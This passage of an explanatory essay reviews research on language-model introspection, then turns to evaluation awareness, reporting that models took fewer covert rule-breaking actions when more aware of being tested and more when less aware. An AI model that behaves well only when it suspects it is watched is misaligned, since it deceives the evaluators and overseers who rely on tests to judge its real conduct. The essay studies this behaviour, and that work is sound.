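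Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B first reproduced the pattern that Lindsey had found in Claude, but they also frequently classified the new trials as insertions. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer about its activations, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed this version. Using a different method, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept reliably.

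Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own hidden activity. A simple classifier given only the unprocessed input words did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. Those experiments therefore don't demonstrate any access to internal states.

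Lindsey's experiment does, because the insertion happens inside the network. But a detector needn't represent what it detects. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity exceeds a threshold. Its reports would depend on the internal state and might be very accurate. The program that multiplies 17 by 23 twice and warns of a difference is similar. Singh and colleagues want to see something closer to the reflection Maes described, in which a program obtains a description of its own state and acts on that description. They say these tests can't establish that language models have this ability, but they don't claim that the models lack it.

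Noticing an anomaly also doesn't mean that the model treats the network as itself. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model detected insertions best when it answered as the assistant. It still detected them, but less reliably, when the researchers asked the "user" to report the insertion or removed the roles. When they told a story about a researcher named Alice and an AI named Bob, the model reported insertions that hadn't happened. The link between the word "I" and the model's internal states seems to be partial and to depend on how the conversation is set up.

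Ordinary internal states may differ from inserted ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a moderate overlap between the parts of a network used to report inserted signals and those used to report naturally arising ones. It leaves open whether models have privileged access to their internal states before researchers train them to report such signals.

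### Evaluation awareness

Self-knowledge matters more when a model uses it to choose what to do. A model that works with tools may recognise that its task is a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run.

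A model can recognise a test without identifying itself. Its training text includes many exam papers and descriptions of AI experiments, so it could classify a prompt as that kind of text, as it might classify another as a recipe. But if a model finds a folder of confidential files, writes in its reasoning that somebody is probably testing whether it will copy them, and leaves them alone for that reason, it has applied a general fact about how people test AI systems to its own next action. Ward's system did not make this connection when it sent its users no updates.

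The rise to 20.6 percent means only that the model recognised tests more often. To find out whether this recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to vary how aware a model is of being tested and see whether its actions change. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this, and reported that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their awareness of being tested was increased, and more when it was reduced. This is better evidence than any of the introspection experiments that a model uses information about its own situation to choose its actions. The method doesn't require access to activations, since the clues that the model is being tested can all be in the prompt.

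One training run can't establish what caused the rise, so it doesn't confirm Finnveden's argument. A model may become better at recognising tests simply by becoming better at reading. In a fairer test, developers would take two copies of the same pretrained model, reward one for the results of its actions, and train the other on fixed records of the same tasks. They could then tell both that systems of their type make a particular mistake, and see which one starts checking its own work for it.
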